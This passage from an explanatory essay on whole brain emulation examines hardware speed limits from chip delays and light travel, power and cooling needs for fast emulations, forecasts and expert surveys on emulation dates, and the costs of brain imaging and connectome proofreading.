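times sooner. With p at 90%, 1,000 copies finish only 9.9 times sooner, while one mind at 1,000 times human speed finishes 1,000 times sooner. Copies also have to explain to each other what they have learned, which a single mind doesn't. Parallel hardware can supply any number of copies that someone will pay for, so only the speed of a single mind raises a separate technical question.

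### The delay ceiling

Suppose the shortest delay between two neurons on different chips is d. A chip can simulate at most that much time on its own before its spikes are due elsewhere. If computing the step takes a real time c and delivering the spikes takes L, the speed-up can't exceed

d / (c + L)

Detailed models of the cortex usually advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, because some neighbouring neurons exchange signals that quickly. At the 1.07 microseconds per link that Feng and colleagues report for LineShine, such a model could run at most about 93 times faster than real time (0.1 milliseconds divided by 1.07 microseconds), even if the arithmetic took no time. Adding processors doesn't raise this limit, and messages that cross several links lower it.

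Learning takes a long time to watch, so neuroscientists want fast simulations for a reason similar to that of Hanson's managers. *Communication Architecture Enabling 100x Accelerated Simulation of Biological Neural Networks* (Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2020) works out what is needed to simulate a billion neurons at 100 times real time. At that speed, each step has to finish within one microsecond.

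Kauth and colleagues first considered a grid in which each chip passes messages only to its neighbours. With 1,000 neurons per chip, each chip covers a patch of cortex about 0.11 millimetres wide. A spike in a fast nerve fibre travels six millimetres in 0.1 milliseconds, so its message must cross about 53 chips in one simulation step. At the target speed, that leaves less than 20 nanoseconds per chip, which they judged infeasible. They put the practical minimum at about 100 nanoseconds, which would limit this grid to a speed-up of about 19. They proposed adding links that skip over many chips, and concluded that the next generation of machines could then reach the target.

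The same group then built a smaller machine from 35 circuit boards. Each board contains an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. In *neuroAIx-Framework*, Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023) report that the machine ran the standard one-square-millimetre cortical circuit, with 77,169 neurons, at 20 times real time. In *Building on models*, Plesser, Davison and colleagues (2025) still described it as the fastest solution so far.

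With only 77 neurons, a thousandth of the original number, the machine reached just 34 times real time. In tests with silent neurons, a step on 25 boards took about 2.9 microseconds, including 2.1 microseconds of waiting for messages between boards. Each step simulates 0.1 milliseconds, which gives the factor of 34. A single board, which had no messages to wait for, ran the 77-neuron network at 124 times real time. This is good evidence that the delay ceiling is real, since removing nearly all the work barely raised the speed of the 25-board machine.

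### Raising the ceiling

The maximum speed of a simulation depends on the shortest delay between chips, and most delays in the brain are much longer than 0.1 milliseconds. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) gives delays from under 0.1 to over 10 milliseconds, depending on distance. Plesser and colleagues expect larger networks to be comparatively easy because the longer delays between distant neurons give the program more time.

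Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026), in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, put this into practice with a model of the macaque visual cortex. The shortest delays in their scheme are 0.1 milliseconds within an area of cortex and 1 millisecond between areas. Simulators usually scatter neurons across the machine to balance the work, so every computer must exchange spikes with every other at each step. Lober and colleagues kept each area together, so the whole machine had to exchange spikes only once per simulated millisecond. At LineShine's message time, that would raise the speed limit set by long-distance traffic from 93 to about 930 times real time.

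They also found that today's simulations run well below the maximum possible speed. Programmers had blamed slow networks for delays that mostly came from waiting for the slowest computer to finish its step. Exchanging spikes less often also reduces this waiting, because random differences in how long each computer takes partly average out over the ten steps between exchanges.

A human brain would benefit less than the macaque model. If the human neocortex's 164 trillion synapses are divided among about 100 areas and each synapse takes 18 bytes, one area needs about 30 terabytes. That would fill the memory of about 100 of today's AI chips, which would still have to exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds.

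Engineers can also shorten the message time by packing chips more closely. Kauth and colleagues measured about 0.8 microseconds between their boards. *A System-on-Chip Based Hybrid Neuromorphic Compute Node Architecture* describes a design whose predicted speed depends on reaching 0.5 microseconds. Delays within a single chip can be far shorter. *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (2026) reports a spiking network whose shortest connections take 11 nanoseconds on average. Its designers had deliberately lengthened those delays so they could measure the spikes.

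The table gives the highest possible speed-up if computing takes no time and each spike crosses only one link.

| Time to deliver a spike | Shortest delay 0.1 ms | Shortest delay 1 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 microseconds (LineShine) | 93 | 930 |
| 0.8 microseconds (linked FPGA boards) | 125 | 1,250 |
| 0.5 microseconds (proposed design) | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 microseconds (practical minimum for custom links) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
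| 11 nanoseconds (within one chip) | 8,900 | 89,000 |

Analog chips do not have to compute the passage of time. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) reports that the first BrainScaleS system handled more synaptic events per second than any earlier simulation of a network as complex as the cortical circuit. It also describes the system's speed as independent of network size. That is true of the circuits themselves, but a large network needs many wafers, the silicon discs normally cut into chips. Kauth and colleagues note that one BrainScaleS wafer holds only 4,000 to 5,000 neurons if each has a biologically realistic number of inputs. At that density, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would need more than three million wafers.

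Messages between wafers again limit the speed. At the system's 10,000-fold acceleration, a network message that takes 500 nanoseconds arrives five simulated milliseconds later. That delay is short enough for the brain's longest connections but too long for most of the others.

### The limit set by light

Even perfect electronics can't deliver a spike faster than light. At half the speed of light, a signal on a circuit board is about 1.25 million times faster than one in the quickest nerve fibres. A machine the size of a brain could therefore run about a million times faster than a person before its wires alone delayed the spikes. A larger machine has a proportionally lower limit. If areas of cortex have to exchange spikes after 1 simulated millisecond, the maximum width of the machine is

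150 kilometres / speed-up

Signal delay is not a practical constraint on the machine's size at human speed. At 1,000 times human speed the machine has to fit within 150 metres, and at a million times, within 15 centimetres. Chips that exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time have to sit within a tenth of those distances. Running a mind faster therefore requires a smaller computer, even though it also takes more hardware and produces more heat.

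### Speeds compared

The next table combines these limits with the earlier estimates of computing, memory and power. The simple model is the integrate-and-fire version of the earlier worked example, and the detailed model is the five-compartment version. Both update synapses only when spikes arrive.

| Speed-up | Model | FLOP/s | Data read per second (petabytes) | Power on today's chips | Power in 2050 | Maximum width |
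|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple | 4.4 × 10^15 | 1.8 | 7.4 megawatts | 0.04 to 0.7 megawatts | 150 km |
| 1 | Detailed | 5.2 × 10^17 | 71 | 19 megawatts | 0.09 to 1.9 megawatts | 150 km |
| 10 | Simple | 4.4 × 10^16 | 18 | 74 megawatts | 0.4 to 7 megawatts | 15 km |
| 10 | Detailed | 5.2 × 10^18 | 710 | 190 megawatts | 0.9 to 19 megawatts | 15 km |
| 1,000 | Simple | 4.4 × 10^18 | 1,800 | 7.4 gigawatts | 40 to 700 megawatts | 150 m |
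| 1,000 | Detailed | 5.2 × 10^20 | 71,000 | 19 gigawatts | 90 to 1,900 megawatts | 150 m |
| 1,000,000 | Simple | 4.4 × 10^21 | 1.8 million | 7.4 terawatts | 40 to 700 gigawatts | 15 cm |
| 1,000,000 | Detailed | 5.2 × 10^23 | 71 million | 19 terawatts | 90 to 1,900 gigawatts | 15 cm |

Today's figure for the simple model comes from scaling up the energy per synaptic event measured on an RTX 4090 graphics card. It is about 25 times what the model would use if chips could read scattered synapses at full speed. For a rough check, we can use the LineShine nodes in the CerebroSim run, which sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s and would draw about 34 megawatts, based on the machine's power in the TOP500 test. If all that arithmetic were as useful as the operations counted here, the nodes could run the simple model at 5.6 times human speed, using about 6 megawatts for each multiple of human speed.

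The detailed model takes over 100 times more arithmetic than the simple-neuron model but only about 2.5 times more power. Most of its extra work is updating neurons, whose data the program can read in order at full speed. The estimate is less certain than the one for simple neurons because there is no measurement to base it on.

The range for 2050 assumes that power falls from today's level by a factor of 10 if ordinary chips stop at their estimated limit, and by a factor of about 200 if a successor technology matures. Present trends would reduce it by a factor of about 23. Better designs could also reduce power. *NeuroRing* (2026) lists a single newer FPGA that ran the cortical circuit slightly faster than real time using 21 nanojoules per synaptic event, compared with 74 for the graphics card.

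Both models could plausibly run at human speed by 2050, even if chips improve slowly. But the fastest published run of a brain-sized network was 65 times slower than that.

Ten times human speed also looks plausible. Each step would last 10 microseconds, long enough for a message to cross several of today's links between chips. Even the highest power estimate for 2050 is less than half of what LineShine uses. At 100 times human speed, a simulation with simple neurons would need about 32 megawatts if present trends continue, which a government could supply. But each step would last only one microsecond, and a mind could not run much faster than that without a new kind of link between chips.

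Running a mind at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, would require new technology. Each step would last 100 nanoseconds, and Kauth and colleagues' minimum link time would use up all of it, so engineers would probably have to build each area of cortex as a single tightly packed module. Power is less of an obstacle, because companies already build sites that draw a gigawatt. The table may even overstate the power needed. At 700 megawatts, the machine could have about 500,000 chips of today's wattage, each holding less than four gigabytes of synapse data. That may be small enough to store directly on the processor, where reading it takes much less energy.

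Running a simulated mind at a million times human speed would exceed the limits of every known way to build a computer. Each step would last a tenth of a nanosecond, less than one clock cycle of LineShine's processor. Even with a mature successor technology, the simple model would release about 36 gigawatts of heat inside a ball 15 centimetres wide. Hanson imagines cities in which cooling pipes take up half the volume, bringing in icy water and carrying it away near boiling. Cooling the ball with water heated over the same range would take 86 cubic metres per second, which would have to flow at almost five kilometres per second even if the ball's whole cross-section were pipe.

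Such a mind wouldn't violate the laws of thermodynamics. If the simple model ran at the Landauer limit and erased 10,000 bits per operation, it would release only about 130 kilowatts of heat at this speed, which water could carry away. But the hardware would have to be hundreds of thousands of times more efficient than the successor assumed in the table. Bostrom's millennium of work in a day would therefore require much more advanced technology than trends suggest for 2050.

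Hanson's claim that cost is proportional to speed holds up better than his estimates of speed. If power rises in proportion to speed, a year of simulated experience uses the same amount of electricity at any speed. For the simple model, that electricity would cost about $6.5 million on today's chips and $30,000 to $650,000 in 2050. Only the bottom of the 2050 range is comparable to an ordinary salary, and that excludes the cost of hardware. Hanson's claim that ems would use less energy than brains is much less accurate, since 36 kilowatts is about 1,800 times what a brain uses.

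### Bodies, surroundings and conversation

A simulated body and its surroundings have to speed up along with the brain. At 1,000 times human speed, simulating them increases the simple model's arithmetic by up to about a quarter and the detailed model's by very little. Delay is again the harder requirement to meet. If touch needs an update every simulated millisecond, the physics engine has to finish each update in one microsecond, and it can't start the next one early because that update depends on where the body has moved.

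A faster mind would need a smaller physical body, because shorter limbs swing more quickly. Hanson expects a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, to find a body about a millimetre tall the most natural to control. Gravity would seem weak to it. A body 1.7 millimetres tall takes about 19 milliseconds to fall its own height, which would feel like 19 seconds to a kilo-em, while a person falls their own height in about 0.6 seconds.

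Ems can talk comfortably only if replies arrive within a normal reaction time. Hanson calculates that kilo-ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality. The figure is consistent with a human reaction time of a tenth of a second, which shrinks to 0.1 milliseconds for a kilo-em, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. On the same basis, minds running at a million times human speed would have to be within 15 metres of each other. Optical fibre carries signals at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so in practice the limit for kilo-ems would be nearer 10 kilometres. A message sent 10,000 kilometres through fibre would take 50 subjective seconds to reach a kilo-em, and the reply would take another 50.

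*Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* notes that humans speak about two words per second, so a kilo-em talking with one would wait more than eight minutes of its own time for each word. Laboratory experiments wouldn't speed up either, so an hour-long reaction would last six weeks for the em waiting on it. A kilo-em would therefore gain most in work done entirely inside computers, such as programming or mathematics. In other work, it could save money by slowing down or pausing whenever it had to wait.

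## Forecasts and expert surveys on the date

Hardware that can run a human brain model at human speed looks plausible by 2050, but published dates for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to the 2120s. The later dates mostly reflect the need for far more brain data than anyone can collect today.

The table compares five forecasts. *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (Igarashi, 2025) extrapolated trends in supercomputers, cell classification, brain recording and connectomics (the mapping of neural wiring). Schons gave a personal estimate after talking to more than 50 researchers. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) generated 100,000 random scenarios, and *The Prospects of Whole Brain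 Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) compared possible futures up to 2063.

| Forecast | What the date refers to | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igarashi | Simulation at the level of cells | About 2034 | Later than 2044 |
| Schons | Emulation of a generic brain | 2030s | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years after that |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (median) | Emulation that behaves just like the original | 2065 | 2125 |
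| Sandberg (median) | Emulation of a scanned brain | – | 2064 |
| Eth and colleagues | Emulation that keeps a person's memories | – | By 2063 |

### Trends and expert judgement

Igarashi's target is the easiest in the table, because a cellular-level simulation does not have to copy any particular animal. He also expects a simulation of this kind for a marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. The computing side of the mouse forecast seems to be on schedule. GeekWire lists Igarashi among the researchers who ran the simulation of the 9-million-neuron mouse cortex on Fugaku in 2025.

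The wiring data may arrive too late to be used fully in a mouse brain simulation in 2034. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. That would leave about a year to map the rest and build a model, so a simulation in 2034 would probably still rely on statistical estimates for much of the brain's wiring.

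Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish within three to eight years, given an investment of about $100 million. If that succeeds, he estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and the first human one tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. In May 2026 the Allen Institute gave the same three-to-eight-year range for the fly and the fish, and described human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

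These two estimates are not independent. Schons led the project behind the 2025 report on brain emulation, and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute is one of its authors. The 2026 online memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also puts human emulation decades away unless AI speeds up the work, but it relies mainly on Schons and the same report. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so agreement among them adds little to the evidence from any one of them.

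### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed people outside that group. Between August and October 2024, they emailed researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and people who had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They received replies from 33 engram researchers and 279 conference presenters, or 12.1% and 7.3% of the working addresses, and 230 people finished the survey. The low response rate is less of a concern than it might be because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which gave enthusiasts for emulation no special reason to reply.

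The survey asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. These are the median answers:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

At least half of the respondents therefore gave human emulation less than a 10% chance by 2055. The date of 2125 is only approximate, because the survey offered no options between 2095 and 2125 or between 2125 and 2150. Only 10.3% of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

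Respondents to the survey also estimated whether a preserved brain would contain enough information for an emulation. They assumed that a laboratory had chemically fixed an animal's brain and stored it at low temperature, with ideal results. If modellers had only general knowledge of how that species' neurons behave, the median probability that they could in theory emulate the animal, including its long-term memories, was 40%. If they also had recordings from the same animal's brain cells, the median rose to 62%. Respondents evidently think structure alone might leave out something important.

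Respondents disagreed sharply, which the medians do not show. On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Respondents who rated themselves as experts on memory, brain preservation or neural modelling did not answer significantly differently from the rest, which suggests that the specialists have no decisive evidence that their colleagues lack. Some respondents called their own views on how the brain stores memories "wild speculation".

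Other neuroscientists are even more doubtful. One quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* (2025) would be shocked if mind uploading worked within 100 years, but thinks it might work in 200.

### Checking older forecasts against events

In Sandberg's model, emulation needs a sufficiently powerful computer that some project can afford, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. It arrives when the last of these is ready:

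T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The program drew random values for the unknowns in each scenario. The level of detail centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, and the computing budget ranged from $1 million to $1 billion. In these scenarios, serious work on scanning began within 30 years and took about ten years to succeed. The values for the neuroscience varied much more widely.

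The median of 2064 excludes the 20% of scenarios in which computers never become powerful enough for emulation. Counting those scenarios lowers the chance of emulation by 2053 from 25% to 20%. The result also depends heavily on the assumed growth of computing power. When Sandberg replaced a curve that eventually levels off with a simple exponential fitted to the whole history of computing, the median moved to 2115, because the exponential missed the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

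Several of those guesses now look wrong. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of scenarios and scanning in only 8%. But AI companies now spend far more than $1 billion on a single computing site, and scanning a human brain would take much longer than ten years by recent estimates. Sandberg also assumed that computers would have enough storage long before they had enough processing power, but memory now limits brain simulations more than arithmetic does.

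The units may also be wrong. Sandberg equates 10^27 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) with a protein-level simulation, but the 2008 roadmap gives 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP/s for that level, roughly a million times less. If the program contains the same error, its hardware dates would be about 30 years too late, by the roadmap's rule that a factor of ten shifts the date by about five years.

Eth and colleagues considered emulation by 2063 the most likely outcome. Their main technical uncertainty was whether engineers could make tiny probes that record from neurons throughout a living brain. Progress has been slow compared with what a human brain would need. Since 2008, implanted electrodes have gone from recording a few hundred neurons at once to several thousand. Most plans now try to avoid the need for such probes by inferring each neuron's behaviour from preserved tissue.

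Forecasts about computers alone have been more accurate. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (2019) describes a simulation of 6 billion neurons and predicts that the exascale machines of the 2020s would run realistic spiking simulations of the whole human brain. Those machines arrived on time, and one has run a spiking network the size of the human brain. The prediction failed on realism because the network's synapses were generated randomly.

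### Imaging a whole brain

A fruit fly's brain occupies 0.0175 cubic millimetres, a mouse's about 500 and a human's about 1.2 million. The first complete fly connectomes took a decade of sustained work (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, *Connectomes*), but maps of small brains now appear more often. Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe a new map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for an earlier fly connectome, and The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports on his plan to bring the method to other areas of biology.

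Electron microscopes have produced all the complete connectomes so far, but they are slow. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) estimates that one of the fastest would need about 140 years to image a mouse brain and 333,000 years to image a human one. Imaging a human brain in ten years would take some 33,000 of these microscopes, costing about $17 billion in total.

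*Expansion microscopy* could be much faster. It swells the tissue with an absorbent gel until an ordinary light microscope can make out synapses. By the same calculation, a ten-year scan of a human brain would need about 1,100 light microscopes costing $340 million. However, that estimate uses the speed of a real microscope but assumes the tissue is expanded more than the microscope's builders expanded theirs. No one yet has a reliable way to cut a large brain into blocks, before or after swelling it, and damage at the cuts could break the connections the scan is meant to trace.

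The 2026 memo estimates 16,000 microscope-years for a human brain, at a cost of about $4 billion. It assumes optics as fast as those of the existing ExA-SPIM microscope. Collins and colleagues left ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because, even with 24-fold expansion, each image point would cover about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres of tissue, which is probably too coarse to follow every nerve fibre. The memo's estimate therefore depends on a microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and finer resolution, which nobody has built.

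Storing the images is a smaller problem. Imaging a human brain at a resolution of 18 nanometres would produce about 206 exabytes of raw data, which would cost $2.3 billion to store on hard disks at 2023 prices. One recent method compresses such images up to 128-fold with little effect on later tracing, which would reduce the cost to about $18 million.

Collins and colleagues think a mouse connectome is feasible in the next decade or so, and that expansion microscopy might make a human one feasible in 25 to 50 years. On that estimate, a human wiring diagram could become feasible between 2050 and 2075, and modellers would still have to turn it into a working brain model. Schons's date in the late 2040s requires faster progress.

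### Tracing the neurons

Software traces each neuron through the images, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. Proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that proofreading it would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. In the largest reconstructed piece of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full-time for a year.

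Google's PATHFINDER software already reduces the human labour of proofreading about 80-fold. It was trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognise what a plausible neuron looks like. That reduction would lower the Wellcome estimate for proofreading a mouse brain to between $90 million and $260 million. The non-profit company E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels.

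Mapping a human brain would require a far larger cost reduction. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen 165-fold in four decades, from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. For rodents, proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to be about one cent, 100,000 times less than rodent proofreading costs now. That is achievable only if software does practically all the work. Schons calculates that, even with automated proofreading, a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices. His estimate of tens of billions for a complete emulation therefore also depends on cheaper equipment.

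### What a wiring diagram can't supply

Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry, such as which receptors it contains. Expansion microscopy can add this information by using antibodies with coloured dyes that stick to chosen proteins. Each imaging pass can show four to six proteins, and repeated staining has raised this to about 20. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds. At six per pass, 200 proteins would require at least 34 passes over the whole brain, and imaging costs would rise in proportion.

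Recordings from living brains could fill some of these gaps, but they cover too few neurons. The largest can sample about a million mouse neurons 20 times per second, or 20 million measurements per second. Schons assumes that a full recording of a human brain would have to sample all 86 billion neurons 200 times per second, which would require 860,000 times as many measurements per second. In the 1980s, researchers managed about 1,000 measurements per second, so the rate has grown 20,000-fold in roughly 40 years. At the same pace, reaching the rate needed for a human brain would take another 55 years, ignoring the difficulty of reaching neurons deep inside a living person's head.

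Collecting data on both neural activity and brain structure from the same animal is slow, even for a tiny brain. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreading has been the most laborious part.

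The rules by which synapses change are another gap. To observe them directly, researchers would have to follow individual synapses for hours or days, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. The 2026 memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and destroying them at different times to see what has changed. Nobody knows how many such measurements would be enough, but the memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

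### Could AI shorten the schedule?

AI could help with most of the steps done on a computer. Better software could fully automate tracing, search for models that fit the recordings, choose the most informative experiments and design more suitable chips. The survey of neuroscientists closed in October 2024, so its dates don't reflect improvements in AI since then.

The memo considers an extreme case in which AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work) already exists. Proofreading would then be essentially free. Learning how neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, partly because cultured neurons need one to three months to mature. Scanning and testing at least one mouse would take two to four months, and scanning a human brain another two to four. These steps mostly have to happen one after another, so the total is 7 to 20 months.

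Schons doubts that gains from AI would multiply through the whole process. Chemistry and physics determine how long tissue takes to fix, swell and stain, and many skills take years of hands-on practice to learn. These are good reasons to expect a delay after the software is ready, but not a delay of decades. Most physical steps can run in parallel, and the memo puts the unavoidable time for chemically preparing a brain at only several weeks.

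The memo's schedule is still too optimistic about equipment. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes, while manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable instruments per year. The memo assumes that factories could produce the microscopes while other work continued, but building those factories could easily add years unless construction started early.

Validation would be harder to speed up. A model with slightly wrong learning rules might behave normally for minutes but drift over months, which the memo compares to the effects of long-term drug use on personality. To detect such drift, researchers would have to compare emulated mice with real ones, which learn and age at their usual speed. They would also want to find any missing chemical marker before scanning a person, because the scan destroys the brain.

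The memo's conclusion that emulation is decades away applies only if AGI is not developed. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. If that is right and someone funds the work, human emulation becomes technically plausible before 2050, much earlier than the survey's median date. The disagreement over dates is therefore largely about AI.

Advanced AI might also remove the main commercial reason to build emulations. The memo estimates that running one would cost about $40,000 per hour on current hardware. Even at five times human speed, that is 40 times what a senior professional charges for the same amount of thinking, and an AI system would cost even less than the professional. Funding would then have to come from people who want emulations for science, medicine or their own survival.

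### The record of earlier projects

Brain-simulation projects have missed their predicted dates before. Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 and said in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed model of about 31,000 rat neurons, from roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex. The project ended in 2024 without a model of a whole human brain.

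Markram also led the early work on the Human Brain Project, which the European Union supported from 2013 to 2023 and which cost about €600 million. *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* (2017) lists infrastructure to simulate a draft model of the human brain among the project's goals. Supporters acknowledged the risk, and *The future of human cerebral cartography* (2015) describes the project as a bold step that could speed up brain mapping over the next 25 years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising the project's aims and management, and its leadership and priorities soon changed. The project produced useful brain atlases, software and a shared research platform, but did not simulate a human brain.

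Both projects tried to fill in missing measurements with predictions, which *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* (2019) presents as a way around the brain's scale and complexity. Their failures show how easily the leader of a large project can underestimate the shortage of data, but not that current plans for emulation will fail. Those plans also rely on inference, but they would start by imaging every synapse in the brain to be emulated.

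Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation needs, and that slow progress on any of the others could delay the whole effort. Sandberg's model, for example, has no separate requirement for molecular labels or for the rules of learning. Such omissions make forecasts too early, although leaving out progress in AI has the opposite effect.

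The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports that questions remain about whether it would be useful or feasible.
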